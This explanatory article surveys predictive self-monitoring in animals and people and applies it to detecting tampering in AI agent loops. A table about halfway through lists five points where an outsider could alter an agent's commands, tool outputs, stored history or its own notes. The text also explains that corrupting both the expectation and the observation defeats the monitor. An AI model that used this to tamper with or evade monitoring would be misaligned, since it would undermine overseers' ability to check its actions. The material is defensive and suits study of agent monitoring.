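# Predicting Expected Observations as a Self-Monitoring Signal for Agents

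## What does it mean to monitor yourself by predicting what you will observe?

In predictive self-monitoring, an animal or machine checks its own actions by predicting what it will perceive after acting, then comparing the prediction with what it does perceive. Biologists developed the idea around 1950 to explain how animals distinguish the effects of their own movements from events in the world. Engineers call the difference between prediction and measurement a residual and use it to find faults in machinery. For AI agents (programs that pursue a task by issuing commands and reading the results), the same comparison might reveal that somebody has interfered.

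Suppose an agent deletes three files from a folder of ten, expects the listing to show seven items, and sees eight. Perhaps it misspelled a filename, so its command removed only two files. Perhaps it misunderstood the system, and "delete" moves files into a new trash folder, which the listing counts as an eighth item. Another program may have written a log file in the meantime. Or someone may have changed the command before it ran, or the listing before the agent saw it. These cases call for quite different reactions, but the agent can't tell them apart from the count alone.

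The *expected observation* is what the agent predicts it will perceive, fixed before the result arrives. An agent that sees the result before asking itself what it expected can usually find a reason to have expected that result. The *mismatch* is the difference between the expected and the actual observation. A *monitor* is the process that computes the mismatch and raises an alarm when it is too large. *Tampering* is deliberate outside alteration of an agent's commands, actions, observations, memory or outputs.

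### The fly and the fish

A sense organ responds in the same way whether the stimulus is self-caused or external. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) quotes an example from the German physiologist Erich von Holst: shaking a tree branch stimulates certain receptors in the skin and joints, and resting a hand on a branch shaken by the wind stimulates the same receptors. Von Holst called self-caused input *reafference* and externally caused input *exafference*.

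In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz discussed why a scene seems to jump when you press gently on the side of one eye but stays still when you move the eye with its own muscles. The image slides across the retina in both cases. Helmholtz concluded that the brain uses its own command to the eye muscles to compensate for the slide.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) describe an experiment on this in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"). They put a drone fly, *Eristalis*, inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it. This reflex, the optomotor response, keeps a fly on course. If the whole scene slides to the right, a gust has probably pushed the fly to the left, and a turn to the right corrects for it. But when the cylinder stood still, the fly could still turn freely on its own. This is odd because a voluntary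 turn to the left also makes the scene slide to the right, so the reflex should turn the fly straight back.

During a voluntary turn, the nervous system might switch the reflex off, or it might predict the direction and size of the slide and subtract it. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt separated these possibilities by rotating the fly's head 180 degrees about the long axis of the body, which swapped left and right in its visual field. If the nervous system switches the reflex off, the fly should still turn normally. If it subtracts, the reflex should amplify the turn. Suppose the usual rightward slide is +1. An intact fly also expects +1, so nothing remains after subtraction. In the fly with the inverted head, the slide is −1 but the expectation is still +1, so −2 remains, as if the world were moving left at double speed. The reflex turns the fly further left to follow, which produces more leftward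 slide, and so on.

After the operation, the fly circled without stopping, clockwise or counterclockwise at random, but it moved almost normally in darkness, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*. So the operation had not simply ruined its walking.

The neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently reached a similar result in the same year. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how he rotated one eyeball of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other eye with foil. The fish also circled. Sperry then removed different parts of the nervous system in different animals. The circling continued without the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum, but stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual centre in the midbrain) that received input from the rotated eye. He inferred that visual signals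 and a signal about the animal's own movement meet there.

Both experiments point to an internal signal that carries information about the movement, but the standard accounts probably shouldn't stop there. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, note that Mittelstaedt himself saw a gap within a year. The fly could have an inner drive to turn, added to a reflex that never switches off and never receives a prediction. In an intact fly, the reflex would oppose the turn but only weaken it. With the head inverted, the reflex would reinforce the turn, and the fly would spin. The circling therefore rules out the idea that the fly goes blind while turning, but it does not require a copy of the command. The same objection seems to apply to Sperry's fish, whose only open eye also fed movement back with the wrong sign.

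Heisenberg and Wolf had better evidence, from fruit flies. They glued each fly to a meter that measured the twisting force of its attempted turns, and they moved the surrounding panorama with a motor. During a quick voluntary turn, the fly ignored panorama motion in the direction that its own turn would have produced, but it responded fast and vigorously to motion in the opposite direction. A reflex with no information about the turn should respond to both directions, and a fly that could not see during the turn should respond to neither. The difference therefore shows that the internal signal carries the direction of the turn. It does not show whether the signal also carries the turn's size, which a true subtraction needs.

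### From a command to a mismatch

The two 1950 papers left two terms that many writers use interchangeably. Fukutomi and Carlson keep them apart. An *efference copy* is a copy of the motor command that goes to the sensory pathway, where it serves to cancel the input that the movement will cause. *Corollary discharge* is the broader name for any signal from motor to sensory areas that announces an action, including one that only dampens the senses for a moment and predicts nothing in particular. (The circuits behind both are the subject of the next section.)

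A command is not yet a prediction. "Turn left" is a pattern of muscle activity, while the eye delivers moving images, so something has to translate. A *forward model* does this: it is a learned model that turns the current state and a command into a prediction of the sensory result. The *comparator* is the stage at which the prediction and the actual input come together. The whole loop fits in two lines:

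prediction = f(state, command)

mismatch = observation − prediction

In the folder example, the forward model f predicts f(ten files, delete three) = 7. The agent observes 8 files, so the mismatch is 8 − 7 = 1. The monitor also needs a threshold for the mismatch. The threshold can be zero for a file count, but it has to allow for noise with a camera or an eye, because the image never matches the prediction exactly.

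This kind of monitoring depends on where the forward model f comes from and what it includes. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged robot that learned its forward model by walking on flat ground, then used its prediction errors to keep its balance on slopes. This worked, but the model included the pull of gravity as if it were an effect of the robot's own steps. They point out that the robot would therefore fall over on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

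Their remedy is to let the agent learn what happens when it does nothing. They define the effect of an action a, given the current observation x, as

effect(a | x) = E[next observation after a | x] − E[next observation after doing nothing | x]

where E stands for the average over what might happen. Suppose that another program adds one log file to the folder every minute. If the agent does nothing for a minute, ten files become eleven. If it deletes three, ten become eight. The effect of the deletion is 8 − 11 = −3, as it should be, and eight was the correct expectation all along. The mismatch came from a model that left out the background activity of the machine.

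Researchers disagree about what a mismatch means. On the older comparator account, whatever the forward model fails to predict has an outside cause. Wilkins and Stathis instead model outside influences explicitly and treat any remaining error as a fault in the model, to be trained away. Neither reading is safe for an agent that needs to detect tampering. On the comparator account, the agent will attribute its own model's errors to outside causes. If it always trains the error away, it will learn to treat persistent interference as normal, much as the robot learned gravity. The subtraction also works only if outside influences are the same whatever the agent does, which is not the case if a tamperer waits for a delete command before acting.

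In AI research, the counterpart of the forward model is a *world model*, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) list five functions that such models serve in animals, one of which is separating self-caused input from external input. They think none of the five biological lessons is currently central to how developers build AI.

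### The loop of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model also has commands and observations, both in the form of text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, the *harness*, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and permissions, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and generates more tokens. These form either a final answer or a *tool call*, such as a shell command that lists a folder. The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer for the user.

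No step in this loop compares what the model expected with what it observed, which matters for self-monitoring. The tool's output is added to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The model may notice that eight is not seven, but no step requires it to have written down "seven" beforehand.

Codex also keeps every request stateless, so the harness sends the conversation history back to the model each time, including the model's own earlier messages and tool calls. A fly's copy of its command stays inside the fly, whereas a Codex agent gets its last command back as text, through the same channel as the results. When the history grows past a set length, Codex *compacts* it, replacing the list of past items with a shorter one that represents the conversation.

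Bolin is explaining engineering choices here and does not discuss attacks. But an outsider could change the text at five places in the loop, and a change at any of them can produce the puzzle of the eighth file.

| Entry point | What the tamperer changes | How the agent comes to expect seven and see eight |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The tool call, after the model writes it and before the harness runs it | The model named three files; the altered call names two |
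| Its execution | The tool, or the machine that runs it | The delete program skips one file and reports success |
| The returned observation | The tool's output on its way back | Seven files remain; the listing has an invented eighth line |
| The stored record | Earlier results in the history, or the summary that replaces them | The folder held eleven files; the record now reads "ten" |
| The agent's own text | Messages or reasoning that the model wrote | The agent deleted two files and predicted eight; its note now reads "seven" |

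In the last two rows, the observation is accurate but the tamperer has corrupted the expectation. This has no close parallel in the 1950 experiments, where the experimenters inverted the input and left the animal's command alone. Because the expectation can be corrupted too, someone who can edit both the note and the listing can make them agree. A later section treats this limit formally.

The agent's own text has a separate row because a language model continues whatever text is already in its turn. Developers use this deliberately with a *prefill*, which is text that someone else puts in the model's turn and the model continues as if it had written it.

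Ordinary operation also changes things at some of these points. Compaction rewrites the stored record by design. Outside servers that supply tools to Codex can change their tool lists mid-conversation, and Codex does not sandbox those tools, so they have to enforce their own restrictions. A monitor that treated every such change as an attack would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

### Measuring surprise and counting alarms

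An agent can subtract a predicted file count from the observed one, but most tool results are text, and subtraction has no obvious meaning for two paragraphs of text. The agent can instead predict something countable, such as the number of lines, or predict whether the command succeeds. It can also measure the mismatch using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token.

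*Surprisal* measures how improbable an observed token was under the model's prediction. It is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, usually to base 2, so a token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the prediction is before the token appears. It is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. High surprisal is suspicious mainly where entropy is low. If the next token is one of sixteen equally likely hexadecimal digits in a random identifier, the entropy is 4 bits and a surprisal of 4 bits is normal, but the same surprisal would stand out in the middle of a stock phrase.

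Two other numbers measure a monitor's performance. The *false alarm rate* is the share of untampered cases that it flags. Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Even at a rate of 1 percent, 300 clean calls would set off about three false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random tampered case a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector with an AUC of 0.9 ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold for flagging cases. An agent in use still has to pick a threshold that gives a false alarm rate its users can accept.

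## How do nervous systems predict the effects of their own actions?

The fly experiments suggest that an internal signal carries at least the direction of a turn. Behaviour alone can't show what such a signal does to the senses, so physiologists began recording from neurons. In singing crickets, the signal dampens hearing. In electric fish, it subtracts a learned prediction from the sensory input. In running mice, it may make neurons fire when the input differs from the prediction, though researchers dispute this.

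Researchers making recordings of this kind have to rule out feedback. A moving animal feels its movement through its muscles, joints and skin, and these sensations could change its hearing or sight without any copy of the command. Fukutomi and Carlson describe the standard solution, blocking the movement while keeping the command. For example, a paralysed electric fish still issues the command for an electric pulse, and an electrode beside its tail detects that command. If a sensory neuron responds differently at that moment, feedback can't be the reason because the fish hasn't moved.

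### The cricket turns its hearing down

A male field cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together. The sound reaches about 100 decibels, and his ears are on his front legs. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, Poulet and Hedwig (2003) played loud, song-like sounds to resting crickets, followed by a quieter test sound, and recorded from a neuron that carries song information to the brain. The loud sounds left a long-lasting inhibition, which reduced the neuron's response to the test sound from 5.6 spikes per burst to 4.4. A cricket's own song could therefore make him less sensitive to other sounds even after he stops singing.

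They then removed one forewing from each cricket, so that it made the singing movements silently, and played it artificial song. Between chirps, the neuron responded to each sound pulse with about five spikes, at 337 per second. During the silent chirps, it produced only one or two, at 97 per second. The inhibition was strongest in the part of the wing stroke when the cricket's own sound would normally have had its greatest effect. It also appeared when they isolated the central nervous system from the wings, which ruled out feedback from the movement as the cause.

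Three years later, Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced the inhibition to a single interneuron, a nerve cell that connects other nerve cells. It inhibits both the endings of the fibres from the ear and the auditory neurons that receive their signals, but it does not help produce the song. Fukutomi and Carlson recount that activating the cell made the auditory neurons less responsive, while silencing it during singing removed the inhibition.

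This corollary discharge involves hardly any prediction. The interneuron fires when the wings close, so its signal carries the timing of the sound, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it carries the pitch or loudness. The circuit even suppressed artificial song played from a loudspeaker. If someone altered the cricket's own song before it reached the cricket's ears, the same cell would presumably dampen it just as well.

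The cricket dampens different senses at different times. Its wind-sensitive hairs, at the rear of the body, detect approaching predators. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* reports that the neurons receiving signals from these hairs are inhibited earlier than the auditory neurons, while the wings open. Stimulating the auditory interneuron had no effect on the wind-sensitive neuron, so a second pathway must exist.

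### The electric fish learns a negative image

Brief deafness works for a cricket because it can still hear in the gaps between its chirps. A similar pause in sensing would not work as well for mormyrids, a family of African fish that hunt by detecting the faint electric fields of worms and insects. These fish also emit short electric pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects, and each pulse leaves the prey-detecting receptors ringing for 100 to 200 milliseconds. That is about as long as the usual gap before the next pulse, so shutting off this sense after every pulse would shut it off nearly all the time.

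The fish does use a brief block, like the cricket's, in the pathway that detects the pulses of other fish. In the pathway that senses nearby objects, the command signal instead strengthens the response, because the fish needs to perceive its own pulse to detect those objects. Both signals come through one small midbrain nucleus. *New research reveals how brains update their predictions*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes this nucleus as a central timing hub, where one adjustment can serve several pathways.

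For the prey sense, the fish learns what its own pulse does and subtracts it. The neurobiologist Curtis Bell discovered this with paralysed fish, as Fukutomi and Carlson describe. Paralysis silences the electric organ, so Bell delivered an artificial pulse each time the fish issued its command. Neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the first brain region to receive these signals, responded strongly at first but barely responded after several minutes. When Bell switched the artificial pulse off, the neurons responded to the command alone, and their response looked like the original one turned upside down. This inverted copy, called the *negative image*, faded as the fish went on issuing commands without a pulse.

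To build the image, the circuit uses small neurons called granule cells, which fire at various delays after each command and together cover the whole period of ringing. They connect to larger neurons that also receive input from the skin. When a granule cell's signal arrives just before the larger neuron produces a certain kind of spike, the connection between them weakens. Otherwise, it slowly strengthens. If the pulse makes the larger neuron fire too much 50 milliseconds after the command, the connections active at that delay weaken until their reduced input offsets the extra excitation. Physiologists call this rule *anti-Hebbian*, because the better-known Hebbian rule strengthens connections between neurons that fire together.

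A small example with invented numbers shows what this rule achieves. Divide the time after a command into an early, a middle and a late part, and suppose that the fish's pulse changes a neuron's firing by +16, −8 and +4 spikes per second. The prediction starts at zero, and after each command it moves halfway towards what arrived:

new prediction = old prediction + ½ × mismatch

| Command | What arrives | Prediction | What remains |
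|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, −8, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 16, −8, 4 |
| 2 | 16, −8, 4 | 8, −4, 2 | 8, −4, 2 |
| 3 | 16, −8, 4 | 12, −6, 3 | 4, −2, 1 |
| 4 | 16, −8, 4 | 14, −7, 3.5 | 2, −1, 0.5 |
| 5, with a worm nearby | 16, −4, 4 | 15, −7.5, 3.75 | 1, 3.5, 0.25 |
| 6, with the pulse off | 0, 0, 0 | 15.5, −5.75, 3.875 | −15.5, 5.75, −3.875 |

At the fifth command, a worm adds 4 to the middle value. The pulse would have hidden this change at the start, but now the change is the largest signal left. At the sixth command there is no pulse, so the neuron outputs only the negative image. If commands continue without a pulse, the negative image will halve each time until it is gone.

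The worm also distorts the prediction. The middle value should be close to −8 by the sixth command, but a single worm has pulled it to −5.75. Slower learning would reduce this error. *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli* (Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell, 2018) reports that the real circuit takes 10 to 20 minutes to learn, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 commands. Over that many commands, the effects of worms should mostly average out, because worms don't time their movements to the fish's pulses.

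Slow learning is a drawback when conditions change, and the fish seems to handle this by combining fast and slow learning. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute (2026) reports in *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* that electron microscopy of the electrosensory lobe shows that it always pairs cells that learn quickly with cells that learn slowly. The fast cells adapt sooner but are more vulnerable to random noise, and the slow ones provide stability.

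### Does the subtraction help the fish?

Finding a small signal by subtracting one large signal from another could easily fail. The pulse might saturate the receptors, or noise in the two large signals might hide the worm's signal. Enikolopov and colleagues tested this by adding a weak, prey-like electric field and measuring how well a neuron's firing revealed it. For one nerve fibre from the skin, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Subtracting the pulse's average effect by computer raised the AUC to 0.72, so the fibre's firing already contained information about the field. An example neuron in the electrosensory lobe reached 0.84 without this computer subtraction.

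The improvement depended on the timing of the pulses. When the experimenters delivered the same pulses independently of the fish's commands, detection dropped and did not recover. When the pulses were tied to commands, detection recovered gradually as the negative image formed. The fish's behaviour also changed. A mormyrid briefly speeds up its commands when it notices something new, and this reaction to the fake prey shrank when the pulses began, then gradually recovered.

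The neurons' average response to the fake prey stayed the same size throughout, while its variability fell. A circuit that worked by lowering its sensitivity would have shrunk the response to the prey too, so this is good evidence for subtraction. The fly experiments could not provide such evidence.

Enikolopov and colleagues also injected a drug that blocks half of the learning rule, so the connections could strengthen but not weaken. The neurons developed a large burst of activity after every command, and the signal that should have removed interference added it instead. Both the neurons and the fish became worse at detecting prey.

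The negative image also has to work when the fish changes its pulse rate. A resting mormyrid emits perhaps 1 to 5 pulses per second, but a foraging one can reach 60, and then the effects of successive pulses overlap. Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, trained the circuit at 10 pulses per second and tested it at higher rates. The median share of the response's original power that remained after learning was 0.34 at 10 pulses per second and 0.63 at 60. Training at 60 as well gave almost the same result, 0.61, so what the circuit learned at the slow rate carried over to the fast one. Cancellation was far from complete in either case. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so 0.34 of the power means about 58 percent of the amplitude remained. Longer training helps. In Muller, Zadina and colleagues' *Continual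 Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* (2019), most output neurons showed full cancellation after more than an hour.

Muller and colleagues point out that the circuit can't build its prediction from the skin's signals, since it would then cancel the worm's signal as well. It builds the prediction from the command and uses the skin's signals only to correct it. As a result, the circuit cancels whatever reliably follows the command, regardless of the cause. All of these experiments rely on this, because the fish is paralysed and the pulse it learns to ignore comes from a laboratory device. The experimenter is in effect tampering after every command, and the fish stops responding to the tampering within about 20 minutes.

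### The mouse and the missing motion

When a mouse runs forward, the scene flows backward past its eyes. In *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (2012), Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener used a virtual tunnel to control this flow. A mouse with its head held still ran on a ball, and its running moved the tunnel on the screens around it. At random moments, the experimenters briefly froze the tunnel while the mouse kept running. Some neurons in primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, fired strongly at the freeze. They responded less when the mouse only watched a replay.

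*Visuomotor Coupling Shapes the Functional Development of Mouse Visual Cortex* (Attinger, Wang and Keller, 2017) proposes an explanation for why a visual neuron would fire when motion disappears. In this model, a signal related to running excites the neuron, and visual flow inhibits it through other cells. The two balance during ordinary running. When the flow stops, the inhibition disappears but the excitation remains, so the neuron fires. This is again a subtraction, but here visual flow is subtracted from the running signal, so missing flow produces activity.

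The three circuits would react quite differently to the same events. Suppose that an action should produce an input of 5 units.

| Circuit | 5 arrives | 8 arrives | 0 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, as in the cricket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation, as in the fish's prey sense | 0 | +3, passed on as a stimulus | −5, passed on as a stimulus |
| Mismatch report, as proposed for the mouse | No alarm | Alarm of size 3 | Alarm of size 5 |

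The gate in the table blocks everything, whereas the cricket's lets some sound through. Still, a gate discards the evidence a monitor would need. Cancellation keeps that evidence and involves the same arithmetic as a mismatch report, but the rest of the brain uses the result differently. The fish treats whatever remains as an electric field in the water, perhaps from a worm. It has no separate signal that its prediction was wrong, which only a mismatch report provides.

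Such alarms may also be specific to one sense, though a mismatch in another sense can amplify them. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* describes mice whose running controlled the visual flow but not the experimental sounds. Freezing the flow for one second produced no measurable response across the recorded neurons of auditory cortex. These neurons did respond when a sound tied to running stopped, and they responded more if the visual flow froze at the same time.

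### Is the mouse's response really a prediction error?

Some visual neurons respond most strongly to slow or stationary patterns, and these would fire when a moving pattern stops, whether or not the mouse had predicted anything. Running also changes activity throughout the mouse's visual cortex, as Pakan, Francioni and Rochefort (2018) describe in *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits*. Together, these two effects might produce a strong response when the pattern freezes while the mouse is running, without any comparison between prediction and input.

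In *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2021) showed mice drifting stripes whose motion did not depend on the mice's running. When the stripes sometimes stopped unexpectedly, many neurons responded strongly, and more so if the mouse was running. The responses were strongest for stripes at each neuron's preferred angle, and the responsive neurons tended to prefer slow motion.

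In *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2023) object partly to the conditions that the earlier definition compared. It took the response to a freeze in the visual flow while the mouse was running and controlling the flow, and subtracted the response to a freeze in replayed flow while the mouse stood still. These conditions differ both in whether the mouse is running and in whether it controls the flow. Suppose a neuron fires 2 extra spikes at a freeze when the mouse stands still, and running doubles every response. The neuron would then fire 4 extra spikes when the mouse runs, whether or not the mouse controls the flow. The definition gives 4 − 2 = 2, which looks like a mismatch response even though control of the flow added nothing. Comparing two running conditions, one with control and one without, would give 4 − 4 = 0.

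Vasilevskaya and colleagues, including Keller, replied in 2023 that one has to compare the two kinds of response directly. They did so and concluded that the boost from running can't explain the mismatch responses in the upper layers of visual cortex. Muzzu and Saleem answered that the new results reinforced many of their own findings and that the field needs a new definition of mismatch selectivity.

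A response to stripes outside the mouse's control could still reflect prediction. A mouse that has spent its life seeing the world flow past as it runs may expect the same in the laboratory, and that expectation fails if the stripes stop while it runs. Attinger and colleagues raised one group of mice with normal coupling between running and visual flow, and another with random coupling. The responses to a freeze depended strongly on this experience. A fixed preference for slow patterns would not by itself explain that, so I expect learned prediction accounts for at least part of the signal. But the 2021 experiment shows that a neuron's response to an unexpected stop isn't enough to identify the neuron as an error detector.

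Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) extend the finding to freely moving people in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*. They used virtual reality and scalp electrodes, and report mismatch responses over the visual areas at the back of the head. The result probably can't settle the argument about mice, because a scalp electrode combines the activity of many neurons and can't show what each one responds to.

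### The cerebellum as a forward model

The fish's electrosensory lobe closely resembles the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for coordination and motor learning. Both have granule cells whose long fibres run across the branches of much larger cells. *The Forward Model* (Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea, 2021) reports that in the human cerebellum, about 250 million incoming fibres contact 50 billion granule cells, which then converge on 15 million large output cells called Purkinje cells. The expansion from incoming fibres to granule cells could give the circuit a very large number of signals to build predictions from, much as the fish builds its negative image from granule cells with different delays.

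Welniarz and colleagues argue that the cerebellum predicts the sensory effects of an action and compares them with the actual feedback. It receives a copy of the motor command from the cortex and sensory feedback from the body, and it has the connections to send an error signal back to the cortex. Its local wiring is very similar throughout, but its regions connect to different parts of the brain, so the same computation might serve movement, perception and the sense of agency (the experience of causing one's own actions).

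Fukutomi and Carlson review recordings in monkeys that give better evidence for this than anatomy, which only makes it possible. Kathleen Cullen and her colleagues found neurons deep in the cerebellum that respond to unexpected head or body motion during active movement. They then added a load to the monkey's head movements, so that its usual commands no longer had their usual results. The neurons' responses changed gradually from trial to trial, tracking the monkey's adjustment to the load. We would expect this if the circuit were updating a forward model.

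Mammals have a related structure, the dorsal cochlear nucleus, which is an early station for hearing with a cerebellum-like layout. Mice make noise when they lick, and neurons in this structure come to respond less to sounds that repeatedly accompany licking, while still responding reliably to other sounds. This is a less clear case than the electric fish, however, because the learning may not depend on a copy of the command. Fukutomi and Carlson caution that feedback from the moving body could also provide the timing.

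### Why it is hard to tickle yourself

Most people can't tickle themselves effectively. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert studied this in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli* (1999). Participants moved a robotic device with their left hand, and a second robot made a matching movement across their right palm. They rated this touch as less ticklish, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch produced by a robot alone.

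The robots could alter the touch that a movement produced while the participant still controlled the movement. In some trials, the touch came 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds late. In others, its direction was rotated by 30, 60 or 90 degrees from the hand's movement. Ratings of ticklishness rose as the delay grew to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation grew to 90 degrees. The effect of rotation favours a specific prediction of the touch over a gate that dulls touch during any movement, because such a gate would not depend on the touch's direction. Participants need not have consciously noticed the changes, since a sensation can become more ticklish without the person knowing why.

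In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays, Frith and Wolpert had two people take turns pressing on each other's finger, and told each to use the same force they had just received. The force grew by an average of 38 percent at each turn. Each person apparently felt their own push as weaker than it was, so they pressed too hard.

In one experiment, a motor pressed on a participant's finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force. Participants who pressed directly with another finger used too much force, while those who controlled the motor with a joystick were much more accurate. Participants caused the force in both cases, but only direct pressing had the familiar relation between effort in one hand and sensation in the other. This fits a learned forward model, since participants would have had little practice with the joystick.

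### Does prediction weaken perception or sharpen it?

On the usual account, the brain uses its prediction to cancel part of the self-caused input, so a self-caused touch feels weaker. Stenner, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Subliminal action priming modulates the perceived intensity of sensory action consequences*, object that most of the evidence does not separate the effects of acting from those of predicting. A touch or tone that you cause yourself is usually easier to anticipate than one that someone else causes. Adding a delay between the action and the stimulus also changes how predictable the stimulus is. Perhaps people perceive any well-predicted stimulus as weaker, and the motor command has no special role.

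Stenner and colleagues therefore kept the relation between action and result fixed. Participants pressed a left or right button in response to an arrow, and a tone followed 50 milliseconds later. Just before the visible arrow, a hidden arrow appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for most participants to recognise. Participants then heard a second tone and judged which was louder. They were more likely to judge the first tone as softer when the hidden arrow matched the visible one than when it pointed the other way. The tone was equally predictable in both cases, so something about preparing the action must have changed how loud it seemed. This supports a motor contribution to sensory attenuation, but does not show how much of ordinary attenuation comes from it.

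Clare Press, Daniel Yon and their colleagues raised a more basic challenge, arguing that if the brain uses predictions to perceive accurately in noise, it should represent expected input better, not suppress it. In *Action Sharpens Sensory Representations of Expected Outcomes* (2018), Yon, Gilbert, de Lange and Press scanned people who moved one of two fingers while watching a hand on a screen move either the same finger or the other one. When the movements matched, the researchers could identify the seen movement more accurately from activity in visual areas. Activity did fall, but in the parts of those areas tuned away from the expected movement.

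Activity can therefore fall while the signal gets clearer. Suppose cells tuned to the expected movement respond with 10 units and the others with 6. If prediction reduces only the other cells' response, to 2, total activity drops from 16 to 12, but the difference between the two groups doubles from 4 to 8. The drop in total activity would look like cancellation, even though the expected movement stands out more.

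The two sides have also tested their views on touch. Thomas, Yon, de Lange and Press reported in *Action Enhances Predicted Touch* (2022) that a predicted touch on one hand felt stronger when the active hand did not touch anything. They suggested that earlier experiments had found weakening because both hands were touched at once. Job and Kilteni replied with three preregistered experiments in *Action Does Not Enhance but Attenuates Predicted Touch* (2023). They added a condition without a predictive cue and found that the apparent enhancement came from the earlier study's comparison condition. They also found that self-generated touch felt weaker whether or not the hands made contact.

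The reply seems convincing to me for the felt strength of touch. It doesn't refute the brain-scanning result, which concerns vision and measures how distinct a pattern is, not how strong a sensation feels. Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in their review, *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*. They accept that predictive processes contribute to sensory attenuation, but think expectation and interpretation after the event may also contribute, depending on the task.

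The two accounts have different consequences for detecting interference. If the brain weakens only the input that fits its prediction, an altered result should stand out, as the delayed touch did when it felt more ticklish. If the brain instead favours the pattern it expects, a small alteration could be harder to perceive than without any prediction. In *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox* (2020), Press, Kok and Yon proposed that both can happen in sequence. Perception first favours what the person expects, and then the brain strengthens input that is surprising enough. On that view, a large alteration would attract attention, but the person might mistake a small one for the expected result.

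## What interference do people notice in their own actions, and what do they miss?

In many experiments, psychologists have secretly altered the results of people's actions by rotating the path of a cursor, delaying a flash, correcting typing errors or swapping photographs. These experiments work as tampering tests because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can check whether the person compensates for the change, whether they report it, and how they explain the result. People often compensate for changes they don't report, and they sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made.

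### The hidden hand

In 1963, the psychologist Torsten Nielsen asked people to draw a straight line inside a box. A mirror hid each person's hand and showed an experimenter's hand in its place, wearing the same kind of glove and drawing the same line. When the experimenter's hand veered to one side, participants moved their own hand the other way, as if to correct it. They thought the visible hand was their own, and some attributed its drift to causes such as tiredness.

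In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had thirteen people trace lines straight ahead on a tablet, while a mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. In some trials, the computer rotated the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. If the line turned 10 degrees to the right, the hand had to move 10 degrees to the left for the line to look straight. Participants consistently compensated. But when the experimenters asked where the hand had gone, participants grossly underestimated its deviation, and only four gave answers in the correct direction. In another session, they drew the direction with their eyes closed, and these drawings were also poor, so the difficulty was not just in putting a feeling into words.

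Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. Later work suggests this is too strong. *Effects of Hand and Hemispace on Multisensory Integration of Hand Position* compares two measures of where people sense their hand after moving it under a rotated cursor: their reports and the direction in which they move the hand back. Both are biased towards the cursor, but the reports are biased more. The nervous system therefore seems to guide the return movement with better information about the hand than the person can report.

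In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (2021), Pereira, Skiba and colleagues asked whether people have at least some doubt about the deviations they miss. Thirty-one participants used a joystick to move a cursor straight to a target. In 79 percent of trials, the computer rotated the cursor's path by an amount adjusted to each person's performance, about 20 degrees on average. After each movement, participants said whether the cursor had deviated and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They reported 67 percent of the deviations, but they brought the cursor to the target whether or not they noticed one.

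When participants missed a deviation, they were less confident in their answer if the cursor had strayed further from the straight path. Their confidence ratings after a "no" reflected almost all of the information behind the answer, about as much as after a "yes". Participants therefore had some doubt even when they missed a deviation, which a yes-or-no question can't measure. They also had more information than the cursor's path. A detector with the same false alarm rate that used only the cursor's greatest distance from the straight line would have caught 42 percent of the deviations.

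In unaltered trials, however, participants were also less confident when their own imprecise movement had taken the cursor off course, so the doubt was not specific to interference. They raised false alarms in 17 percent of unaltered trials. That rate may be tolerable in an experiment that alters most movements. But if only one movement in a hundred were altered, about 96 percent of reports would be false alarms at the same rates.

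### The typist and the screen

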